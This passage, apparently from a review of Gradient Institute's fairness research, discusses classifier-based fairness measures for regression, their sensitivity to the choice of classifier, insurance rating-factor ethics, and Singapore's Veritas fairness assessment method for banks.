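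They also checked the estimates in 100 synthetic scenarios where they could calculate the true mutual information precisely. The fast estimate was reasonable but less accurate than two slower methods, one using logistic regression and the other using distances between neighbouring points. They reported no training results for sufficiency because the ordinary linear models already satisfied it, so they did not test whether the method can repair a model that violates it.

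*FairReweighing* (Xi and Yu, 2025) measures the trade-off on the same two sources of data, using the institute's separation measure without the normalisation. Its method leaves the training objective unchanged and weights each record by P(a)P(y)/P(a, y), which gives more weight to combinations of group and outcome that are rarer than they would be if the two were independent. On the crime data, this cut mutual information from 0.191 to 0.022, while R² fell from 0.626 to 0.562. Berk's method cut mutual information only to 0.043, with an R² of 0.553. On the law-school data, reweighting cut mutual information from 0.056 to 0.014, while squared error rose only from 0.073 to 0.074.

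Xi and Yu call their method the first designed specifically for separation in regression, a claim that overlooks the institute's February paper. They did not test the institute's method, so their results do not show which is better. Their proof that reweighting achieves separation assumes that, among people with the same outcome, the other inputs are unrelated to the protected attribute. Under that assumption, deleting the attribute from the inputs would also achieve separation.

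They also extended the measure to continuous attributes such as age by replacing the classifiers with linear regressions that predict the attribute. As printed, one of these regressions uses the prediction where a measure of separation needs the true outcome. If this is not a misprint, the extended measure tests sufficiency instead of separation.

### When the classifier misleads

All of these measures depend on the classifiers that guess the group. If a classifier does no better than chance, the score may be fair or the classifier may be too weak, and Steinberg and colleagues acknowledged that it is hard to tell which. A weak classifier tends to make the model look fairer than it is when measuring independence. Separation compares two classifiers, so the error can go either way. The model looks fairer than it is if the classifier that uses both the outcome and the score is weak, and less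 fair than it is if the classifier that uses only the outcome is weak.

Almajed, Tabar and Najafirad (2024), in *On the Consistency of Fairness Measurement Methods for Regression Tasks*, tested whether the density-ratio version agrees with other measures. They trained 22 models on each of three datasets and compared how the measures ranked them. For independence, the ratio's rankings had an average correlation of about 0.95 with those of three other methods on law-school data, but only about 0.36 on medical insurance costs. For separation, the correlation with another method fell from 0.86 to −0.17. This disagreement doesn't show which measure is wrong, and Almajed and colleagues recommend using several. The result matters to the institute because insurance was one of its intended uses.

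In *A Comprehensive Evaluation of the Sensitivity of Density-Ratio Estimation Based Fairness Measurement*, the same team changed the classifier used to estimate the ratio (Almajed, Tabar and Najafirad, 2025). They found that close relatives of logistic regression ranked the models almost identically. A more flexible classifier with a polynomial kernel produced very different rankings, with correlations for independence of 0.15, −0.35 and 0.13 on the three datasets. Changing the classifier could therefore reverse an organisation's view of which model is fairer.

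Extreme probabilities were part of the problem. For one model of the crime data, the independence ratio was 79.78, and the classifier gave 112 communities a probability above 0.999. Capping the probabilities at 0.99 cut the ratio to 8.19, and capping them at 0.9 cut it to 0.94, close to the ideal value of 1.

This criticism applies to the density ratio, which the institute had already warned could depend on a single extreme case. Mutual information is less sensitive because it uses logarithms, although confident mistakes still affect it heavily. With groups of equal size, raising the predicted probability of a person's true group from 0.999 to 0.9999 multiplies the ratio by ten but changes that person's contribution to mutual information by only about 0.001.

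In Almajed and colleagues' synthetic tests, where they knew the true value, logistic regression ranked the datasets almost correctly (correlations of 0.96 or more), while the polynomial version's correlation fell to −0.21 when the groups were far apart. So some of the disagreement came from a poor replacement classifier. But the synthetic groups had bell-shaped distributions of equal spread, which suit logistic regression perfectly, so the result is weak evidence of how well it works on messier data.

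### Publication and software

According to Gradient Institute's *Using probabilistic classification to measure fairness for regression*, the first paper was due to be presented at the 2020 Ethics of Data Science Conference. It lists interest rates, risk scores and payment amounts as possible uses. The second paper seems never to have appeared in a reviewed journal or conference. Its manuscript is marked "Preprint. Under review", and Gradient Institute's *Fast methods for fair regression* still described it as a draft in November 2026.

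The public R package fairmodels implements a simpler form of the measures. Its source file, *Regression metrics*, shows that it calculates the three density ratios but not mutual information. Its manual page, *Fairness check regression*, credits the January paper and warns that this is "an experimental approach" and that the logistic regressions may fail to converge on a solution, possibly because the group is very easy to predict. The article introducing the package, *fairmodels* (2021), left out the regression tools because they were still experimental.

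The package uses plain logistic regression, without the non-linear terms that Steinberg and colleagues used in their simulations, so it would probably miss most differences between groups that are only in spread. One of its own tests, *test fairness check regression*, labels a dataset "no bias" although one group's input values have twice the spread of the other's. A user could see no sign of bias in the kind of case the January paper's method was meant to detect.

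Baniecki, Kretowicz and colleagues (2020) presented *dalex*, a Python package for explaining models and checking their fairness. According to Almajed and colleagues, it also estimates density ratios with logistic regression.

### Mutual information in 2025 and 2026

Researchers still use mutual information as a training penalty, but mostly where the outcome is a category. In *A differentiable and uncertainty-aware mutual information regularizer for bias mitigation*, published online in December 2025, Incremona, Pozzi and colleagues designed a penalty for neural networks that make yes-or-no decisions. It replaces each decision with a probability so that training can adjust the network gradually. They report that its running time grows more slowly than the amount of data. *MIFair* (2026) extends the approach to outcomes with several categories and to people who belong to more than one protected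 group, and estimates mutual information from small batches of the training data.

*Separation-Utility Pareto Frontier* (Xu, 2026) avoids the extra classifier when outcomes and groups are categories, by estimating the mutual information for separation directly from the model's predicted probabilities for each combination. Xu notes that methods relying on an auxiliary model may underestimate dependence if that model is poor, a weakness the institute's measure shares. Direct counting tends to overestimate dependence instead. With two groups and yes-or-no outcomes and decisions, the overestimate is about 1/n nats, or 0.01 for a batch of 100 people. The method is hard to extend to continuous outcomes such as premiums or loan amounts, and Xu says that reliable estimates for these remain an open research problem. The institute's idea of guessing the group with a classifier is therefore still relevant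 for regression.

Xu also proved that a trade-off with accuracy is unavoidable when every outcome occurs in every group and, among people with the same outcome, the other inputs reveal nothing about the group. Under these conditions, any model that predicts the outcome better than the best model without the protected attribute must violate separation. On a set of bank marketing records, Xu removed much of the violation with little loss of predictive power, but removing the last part caused a much larger loss.

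## Setting and checking fairness goals in lending, marketing and insurance

Someone must choose a fairness goal before a penalty can enforce it. The institute addressed this choice in a paper on the data insurers use to set premiums, and in a procedure that helps banks set fairness goals and show that they meet them.

### Which data may set a premium

A rating factor is a piece of data that an insurer uses to set a premium, such as a driver's age or a home's postcode. In August 2020 the institute published a paper by Caetano and three of its fellows, Chris Dolman, Seth Lazar and Dimitri Semenovich. According to the institute's *Ethics of insurance pricing*, they argued that an insurer can have legitimate reasons to reject even a lawful factor that helps predict risk.

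Insurance professionals often settle such questions by rules of thumb. They ask whether other insurers use the factor, how well it predicts, whether people would expect it and whether customers can see it. Dolman and colleagues wanted to make the principles behind these intuitions explicit, so they drew on theories of procedural justice, which concerns how people reach a decision, and distributive justice, which concerns who receives the benefits and burdens. They used these theories to divide the actuary's single notion of risk into several types, from which they developed semi-formal criteria for judging a factor.

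The source of a risk might matter when judging whether a premium is fair. Suppose two households each have expected claims of $1,400 a year, one because the owner leaves the doors unlocked and the other because it is in a suburb with many burglaries. A test of predictive power treats the two alike. Someone who thinks people should pay for their choices but not for their bad luck would object to the second household's premium, however well the postcode predicts claims.

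The traditional actuarial view is that premiums should follow risk. The Casualty Actuarial Society's *Practical Application of Bias Measurement and Mitigation Techniques in Insurance Pricing* (2025) discusses this view alongside a newer concern, that a pricing system may charge legally protected groups disproportionately high premiums. There is a strong commercial argument for the traditional view. Suppose an insurer covers 100 homes with expected claims of $600 a year each and 100 with expected claims of $1,400. Ignoring expenses, it breaks even if it charges everyone $1,000. If a competitor can identify the safer homes and offers to cover them for $700, their owners will leave, and the first insurer will lose $400 a year on each remaining home.

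Actuaries Digital's *Virtual Summit Shorts* (2021) describes Fei Huang and Jed Frees's framework for judging rating factors on social and economic grounds. Socially, the framework favours factors that customers can control or that help to cause claims. Economically, an insurer that ignores an important factor risks what actuaries call adverse selection.

There is also a moral case for pricing by risk, which *Premium Justice* makes on egalitarian grounds. The paper describes opponents who consider the practice presumptively unjust, especially when premiums depend on things people can't control. Many of them favour community rating, which forbids insurers to vary premiums by characteristics such as sex or existing illness. But if everyone paid the same for home insurance, people in cheap houses far from any forest could end up subsidising owners of expensive houses in areas prone to wildfire.

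Equal treatment also depends on whether the insurer equalises premiums or markups. Huang points out in UNSW BusinessThink's *A four-step framework* that an insurer can't have both fair premiums and fair markups. With the flat premium of $1,000, owners of the safer homes pay $400 more than their expected claims, and owners of the riskier homes pay $400 less than theirs. With equal markups, the two groups' premiums would again differ by $800.

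Adverse selection can make it expensive to reject a factor, but that doesn't make every useful factor acceptable or refute the modest claim made by Dolman and colleagues. An insurer may be unable to afford to reject a factor that its competitors still use, so a rule for the whole market would often work better. Rejecting a factor also leaves its proxies in place, and in the simulations of hiring and electricity contracts, removing a factor sometimes harmed the group it was meant to help. An insurer therefore needs to examine the resulting prices as well as the list of factors.

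### The assessment method for Singapore

The Monetary Authority of Singapore (MAS), the country's central bank and financial regulator, published its FEAT principles in November 2018. Four of them deal with fairness in decisions that use AI or data analytics:

- F1: the decisions do not systematically disadvantage individuals or groups, unless the firm can justify them
- F2: the firm can justify any use of personal attributes as inputs
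- F3: the firm regularly reviews its data and models for accuracy, relevance and unintentional bias
- F4: the firm regularly reviews the decisions to check that models behave as intended

These principles don't define what counts as a systematic disadvantage or a justification. MAS set up the Veritas consortium, with about 25 members, to put the principles into practice. According to Gradient Institute's *Fairness assessment framework for AI systems in finance*, the institute developed the fairness method during 2020 with the AI firm Element AI, the consultancy EY, the banks HSBC and UOB, and Firemark Labs Singapore, which belongs to the institute's founder IAG. MAS announced the result on 6 January 2021 in a release that Mondo Visione published as *Veritas Initiative Addresses Implementation Challenges In The Responsible Use Of Artificial Intelligence* (2021). The consortium published a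 white paper on the method, another on case studies, and open-source code.

The people who design, build and run a system answer 18 questions about it. An independent assessor then judges how well the system fits the four principles. According to *Responsible AI, FEAT & Veritas* (Li, 2021), a presentation by an MAS official, the team first defines the scope, adapts the assessment to the system and gathers information. It then chooses and justifies its fairness measures, completes the analysis and deals with internal feedback before reporting to anyone outside.

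McCalman, Steinberg and colleagues explained the thinking behind the method in *Assessing AI Fairness in Finance*, a 2022 article in the magazine *IEEE Computer*. MAS had asked them what a bank should do if society demands that its AI be fair. Gradient Institute's *Designing a practical approach to AI fairness* (2022) summarises their answer in three parts.

**Owners state their own goals.** A method for a whole industry can't prescribe one definition of fairness. In hiring, for example, some people defend gender quotas as a correction for discrimination, while others want recruiters not to know an applicant's gender. The bank must therefore choose a goal for each system, preferably while designing it, and provide evidence that the system meets that goal. An expert can then use the evidence to check whether the system does what its owners say, even if the expert doesn't share their view of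 what is fair.

Bankers list the ways the system could help or hurt people, identify who those people are, and then work out how to measure the distribution of each effect, rather than starting with a formula from the research literature. In Gradient Institute's *Fairness Demo*, an interactive simulation of lending, one possible harm is that capable borrowers miss out on loans, so the natural measure is equal opportunity. The two groups in the demo are equally able to repay, but a single threshold for everyone can still treat them unequally because the system can't perfectly distinguish good borrowers from bad ones.

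Most standard measures count every instance of a harm equally, even though a cancelled credit card may only annoy a wealthy customer but devastate someone who is short of money that month. The institute acknowledged that nobody has solved the problem of weighing different harms and benefits against each other, such as the harm of being wrongly refused a loan against the benefit of getting one.

A large bank may have hundreds of models, many of them small experiments, so the method matches the effort spent on assessment to each model's risk. Banks would sort models by complexity, autonomy, the damage a mistake would do and the number of people affected. A model that only informs future research might need no assessment, while the riskiest systems need a full one. Banks already sort models this way by financial risk, and the method is designed to include risks to customers in that process.

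### Marketing a personal loan

The institute, HSBC and Firemark Labs wrote the marketing case study, in which a bank uses a model to choose whom to approach about an unsecured personal loan. The table draws on the institute's account and on *Fairness principles for artificial intelligence and data analytics* (Jamieson and Lai, 2021), a law firm's digest of the white papers.

| Part of the method | In the loan-marketing case |
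|---|---|
| A. Describe the system's objectives and context | Set business and fairness goals, and list the harms and benefits of marketing the loan |
| B. Examine data and models for unintended bias | Past records show a lower approval rate for foreign nationals |
| C. Measure disadvantage | Compare default rates with those of walk-in customers, overall and for at-risk groups |
| D. Justify the use of personal attributes | Leaving out nationality raises the rejection rate for foreign nationals |
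| E. Examine monitoring | Check the system before and during a campaign; senior managers review the results |

The team began from the principle that a marketing system is partly responsible for the good and harm a product does to people who would not have obtained it without the marketing. For example, a campaign that persuades people to smoke is partly responsible for the effects of smoking on them. Counting how many people in each group receive an offer is therefore not enough to assess fairness, because a loan offer benefits someone who can repay but may harm someone who can't.

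One of the measures compares defaults among people who borrowed after marketing with defaults among walk-in customers, who came to the bank on their own. Suppose 1,000 people borrow after a marketing call and 80 of them default, while 5% of walk-in customers do. At the walk-in rate, 50 defaults would be expected, so there are 30 extra. Suppose also that 200 of the 1,000 have low incomes and 30 of them default, compared with the 12 expected at the walk-in rate for low-income customers. Low-income customers then make up a fifth of the borrowers but account for 18 of the 30 extra defaults.

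The comparison shows whether marketing attracts riskier borrowers, but not how many defaults the marketing caused. If 700 of the 1,000 would not have borrowed without the call, the system is, by the team's principle, partly responsible for every default among those 700, because people without a loan can't default on it. A bank could estimate how many defaults the marketing caused by not calling a random selection of customers. It still couldn't identify which ones, since nobody can observe the same customer both with and without a call.

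This gap makes it hard to apply criteria such as equal opportunity to marketing, because these criteria need a record of each person's true outcome. Uplift models predict how much an action, such as a call, will change a person's behaviour. *Fairness Evaluation for Uplift Modeling* (2024) proposes comparing groups using a substitute for the missing true outcomes, so the reliability of the results is limited by the quality of the substitute. Its developers tried the method on a real campaign of promotional offers.

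Deleting nationality also did harm. When the system ignored it, foreign nationals had a higher rejection rate, and Jamieson and Lai report that this justified keeping the attribute under F1 and F2. They also mention "lifting the threshold" for foreign nationals as a remedy. If this means requiring a higher score, the bank would approach fewer foreign nationals, but a larger share of those approached would probably get a loan. This would be an improvement if a rejection does more harm than never hearing about the loan, and owners using the method are meant to make that kind of judgement openly.

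UOB and Element AI worked on credit scoring, according to Finextra's *Monetary Authority of Singapore begins collation of fairness metrics for bank AI*. In credit scoring, the decision grants or refuses the loan, so the bank can compare its decisions with later repayment more directly, at least for people who received loans.

The published cases used synthetic or open data because banks did not want to reveal their customers, priorities or performance. But Gradient Institute's *Using harms and benefits to ground practical AI fairness assessments in finance* (2021), a tutorial at the main academic conference on algorithmic fairness, reports that the developers also applied the method to systems in use at two large banks.

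### Can owners choose easy goals?

A bank that chooses its own fairness test may choose one it knows it will pass. For example, it could name equal opportunity as its goal and provide perfect evidence of meeting it, without reporting whether the model accepts unsuitable applicants far more often in one group than in another. It could also avoid a full assessment by rating the system as low-risk.

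The independent assessor offers some protection, because F1 requires a justification for any systematic disadvantage. But the institute expected assessors mainly to check whether a system meets its stated goals. It proposed disclosure to address the problem of easy goals. If a bank shares parts of the assessment with affected customers, ethics panels, regulators or the public, those groups can challenge the choice of goals.

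This reply works only if banks disclose enough. Jamieson and Lai note that the method imposes no regulatory duties, and the institute could only "hope that institutions begin to publish" their assessments. The confidentiality that kept real systems out of the case studies gives banks a reason not to publish them. The reply is therefore sound in principle, but a bank seems unlikely to disclose enough in practice.

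Yap and Lim (2022), in *A Legal Framework for Artificial Intelligence Fairness Reporting*, propose a stronger version. Companies would report all their uses of machine learning, the fairness measures they chose and the resulting trade-offs, and their methods for reducing bias. They would also release datasets to the public or to an outside auditor. A company could decline, but it would have to explain why. Yap and Lim note that Microsoft's 2021 annual report has more than 100 pages but fewer than ten sentences on the risks of AI. Allowing companies to use an outside auditor would address part of the banks' concern about confidentiality.

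A regulator could also set a minimum standard and leave owners free to add to it. For hiring, the US Equal Employment Opportunity Commission's rule of thumb is that one group's selection rate should be at least four-fifths of another's. Such a rule is difficult to extend to marketing, as the loan case shows, because a bank could satisfy it by pressing more loans on people who are likely to default. A minimum standard for marketing would have to cover what happens to people after they accept the offer.

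*Justified Evidence Collection for Argument-based AI Fairness Assurance* (2025) describes a process in which people from several disciplines and interest groups agree on fairness goals and on the claims that would show the system meets them. Software then keeps collecting evidence for each claim, such as automated test results and documents about the model and data. This resembles the institute's demand that owners state a claim and support it, but it gives other people a say before the bank commits itself and keeps the evidence current. The paper demonstrates the framework on a single illustrative case in finance, so it doesn't establish that a wider group chooses harder goals or that a bank would accept them.

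Most statistical tests of insurance prices assume that the model is fair, and Huang warns that failing to disprove this does not confirm it. If a group is small, there may be too little data to reveal even a large gap. She would require insurers to show that their prices are fair. Under the institute's method, an assessor could ask a bank for the same kind of proof.

The AI Impact Control Panel, the institute's 2022 software for balancing objectives, leaves the choice to the organisation that runs the system, as the Singapore method does.

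### What regulators and the industry took up

The Veritas method influenced a public competition that MAS ran in Singapore in 2021. Entrants had to state their fairness objectives and explain how their product worked with the method, according to APIX's *Global Veritas Challenge 2021* (2021). Ten finalists were to spend eight weeks building prototypes.

The consortium, which then had 27 members, released five more white papers in February 2022, according to Mondo Visione's *Monetary Authority of Singapore-Led Industry Consortium Publishes Assessment Methodologies* (2022). They included a revised fairness method, methods for the other FEAT principles and a checklist for use during software development. The announcement does not list the institute among the four teams behind the new work, so the institute contributed to this phase mainly through the method that others revised. Swiss Re, a reinsurer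 that took part, describes a version with checkpoints throughout development and effort in proportion to the fairness risk. This version keeps the institute's third design choice. The second phase also extended the work to insurance, with cases planned on underwriting life and health policies and on detecting fraudulent claims.

The consortium also released a toolkit, *veritastool*, that turns much of the fairness assessment into code. The PyPI page for version 1.0 has a credit scoring example with sex and marital status as the protected attributes. The user enters three judgements: the concern is with eligible applicants, the priority is benefit, and the impact is significant. The user also picks equal opportunity as the fairness measure and balanced accuracy as the performance measure. Balanced accuracy is the average of the accuracy rates for people who repay and people who don't. The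 toolkit calculates the results, shows the trade-off between the two measures and tests what happens without each protected attribute. It saves everything in a file that an assessor could examine.

If the user doesn't choose a fairness measure, the toolkit chooses one. This helps a bank that has no specialist, but it also lets the bank skip some of the thinking the method was meant to require, because it can report a result without having a reason for using that measure.

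The institute's influence on Australian insurance guidance is harder to establish. In *Protecting the Public Interest in Insurance Pricing* (2024), an Actuaries Institute working group calls legal compliance the minimum for insurers and asks them to consider fairness, affordability and customers' reasonable expectations about data. This is consistent with the view of Dolman and colleagues that a factor's lawfulness doesn't settle whether to use it. The group thanks Dolman for feedback on its paper, which is evidence of a connection but doesn't prove that the 2020 paper shaped the guidance. Huang was a member of the group, and her work with Frees covers similar ground. Some of that work was already entering Australian university courses in 2021.

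The working group considers an insurer's survival as well as fairness. Insurers have failed because they charged too little, and a failed insurer can't pay claims. The group also says that some pricing problems are too hard for individual insurers to solve and may need government and community consultation, which fits the point about adverse selection.

*Fairness and Risk*, published in 2023, credits earlier work by two of the same people. It names Dolman and Semenovich's 2018 paper as the first its authors knew of that tried to bring group fairness into the ethics of insurance premiums. The Australian government's Digital Transformation Agency tells agencies in *Fairness*, part of a tool for assessing the impact of AI, that the right approach to fairness depends on the context and objectives of each use. The institute had built its method on the same idea, but many researchers shared it,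 so the similarity is weak evidence of the institute's influence.

Regulators elsewhere are still working on the problem. In *Algorithmic fairness in the financial sector*, a discussion paper from the French financial supervisor, Chhun, Fliche and Uri (2026) ask how firms can treat customers differently according to risk, as their business requires, without creating unjustified inequalities.
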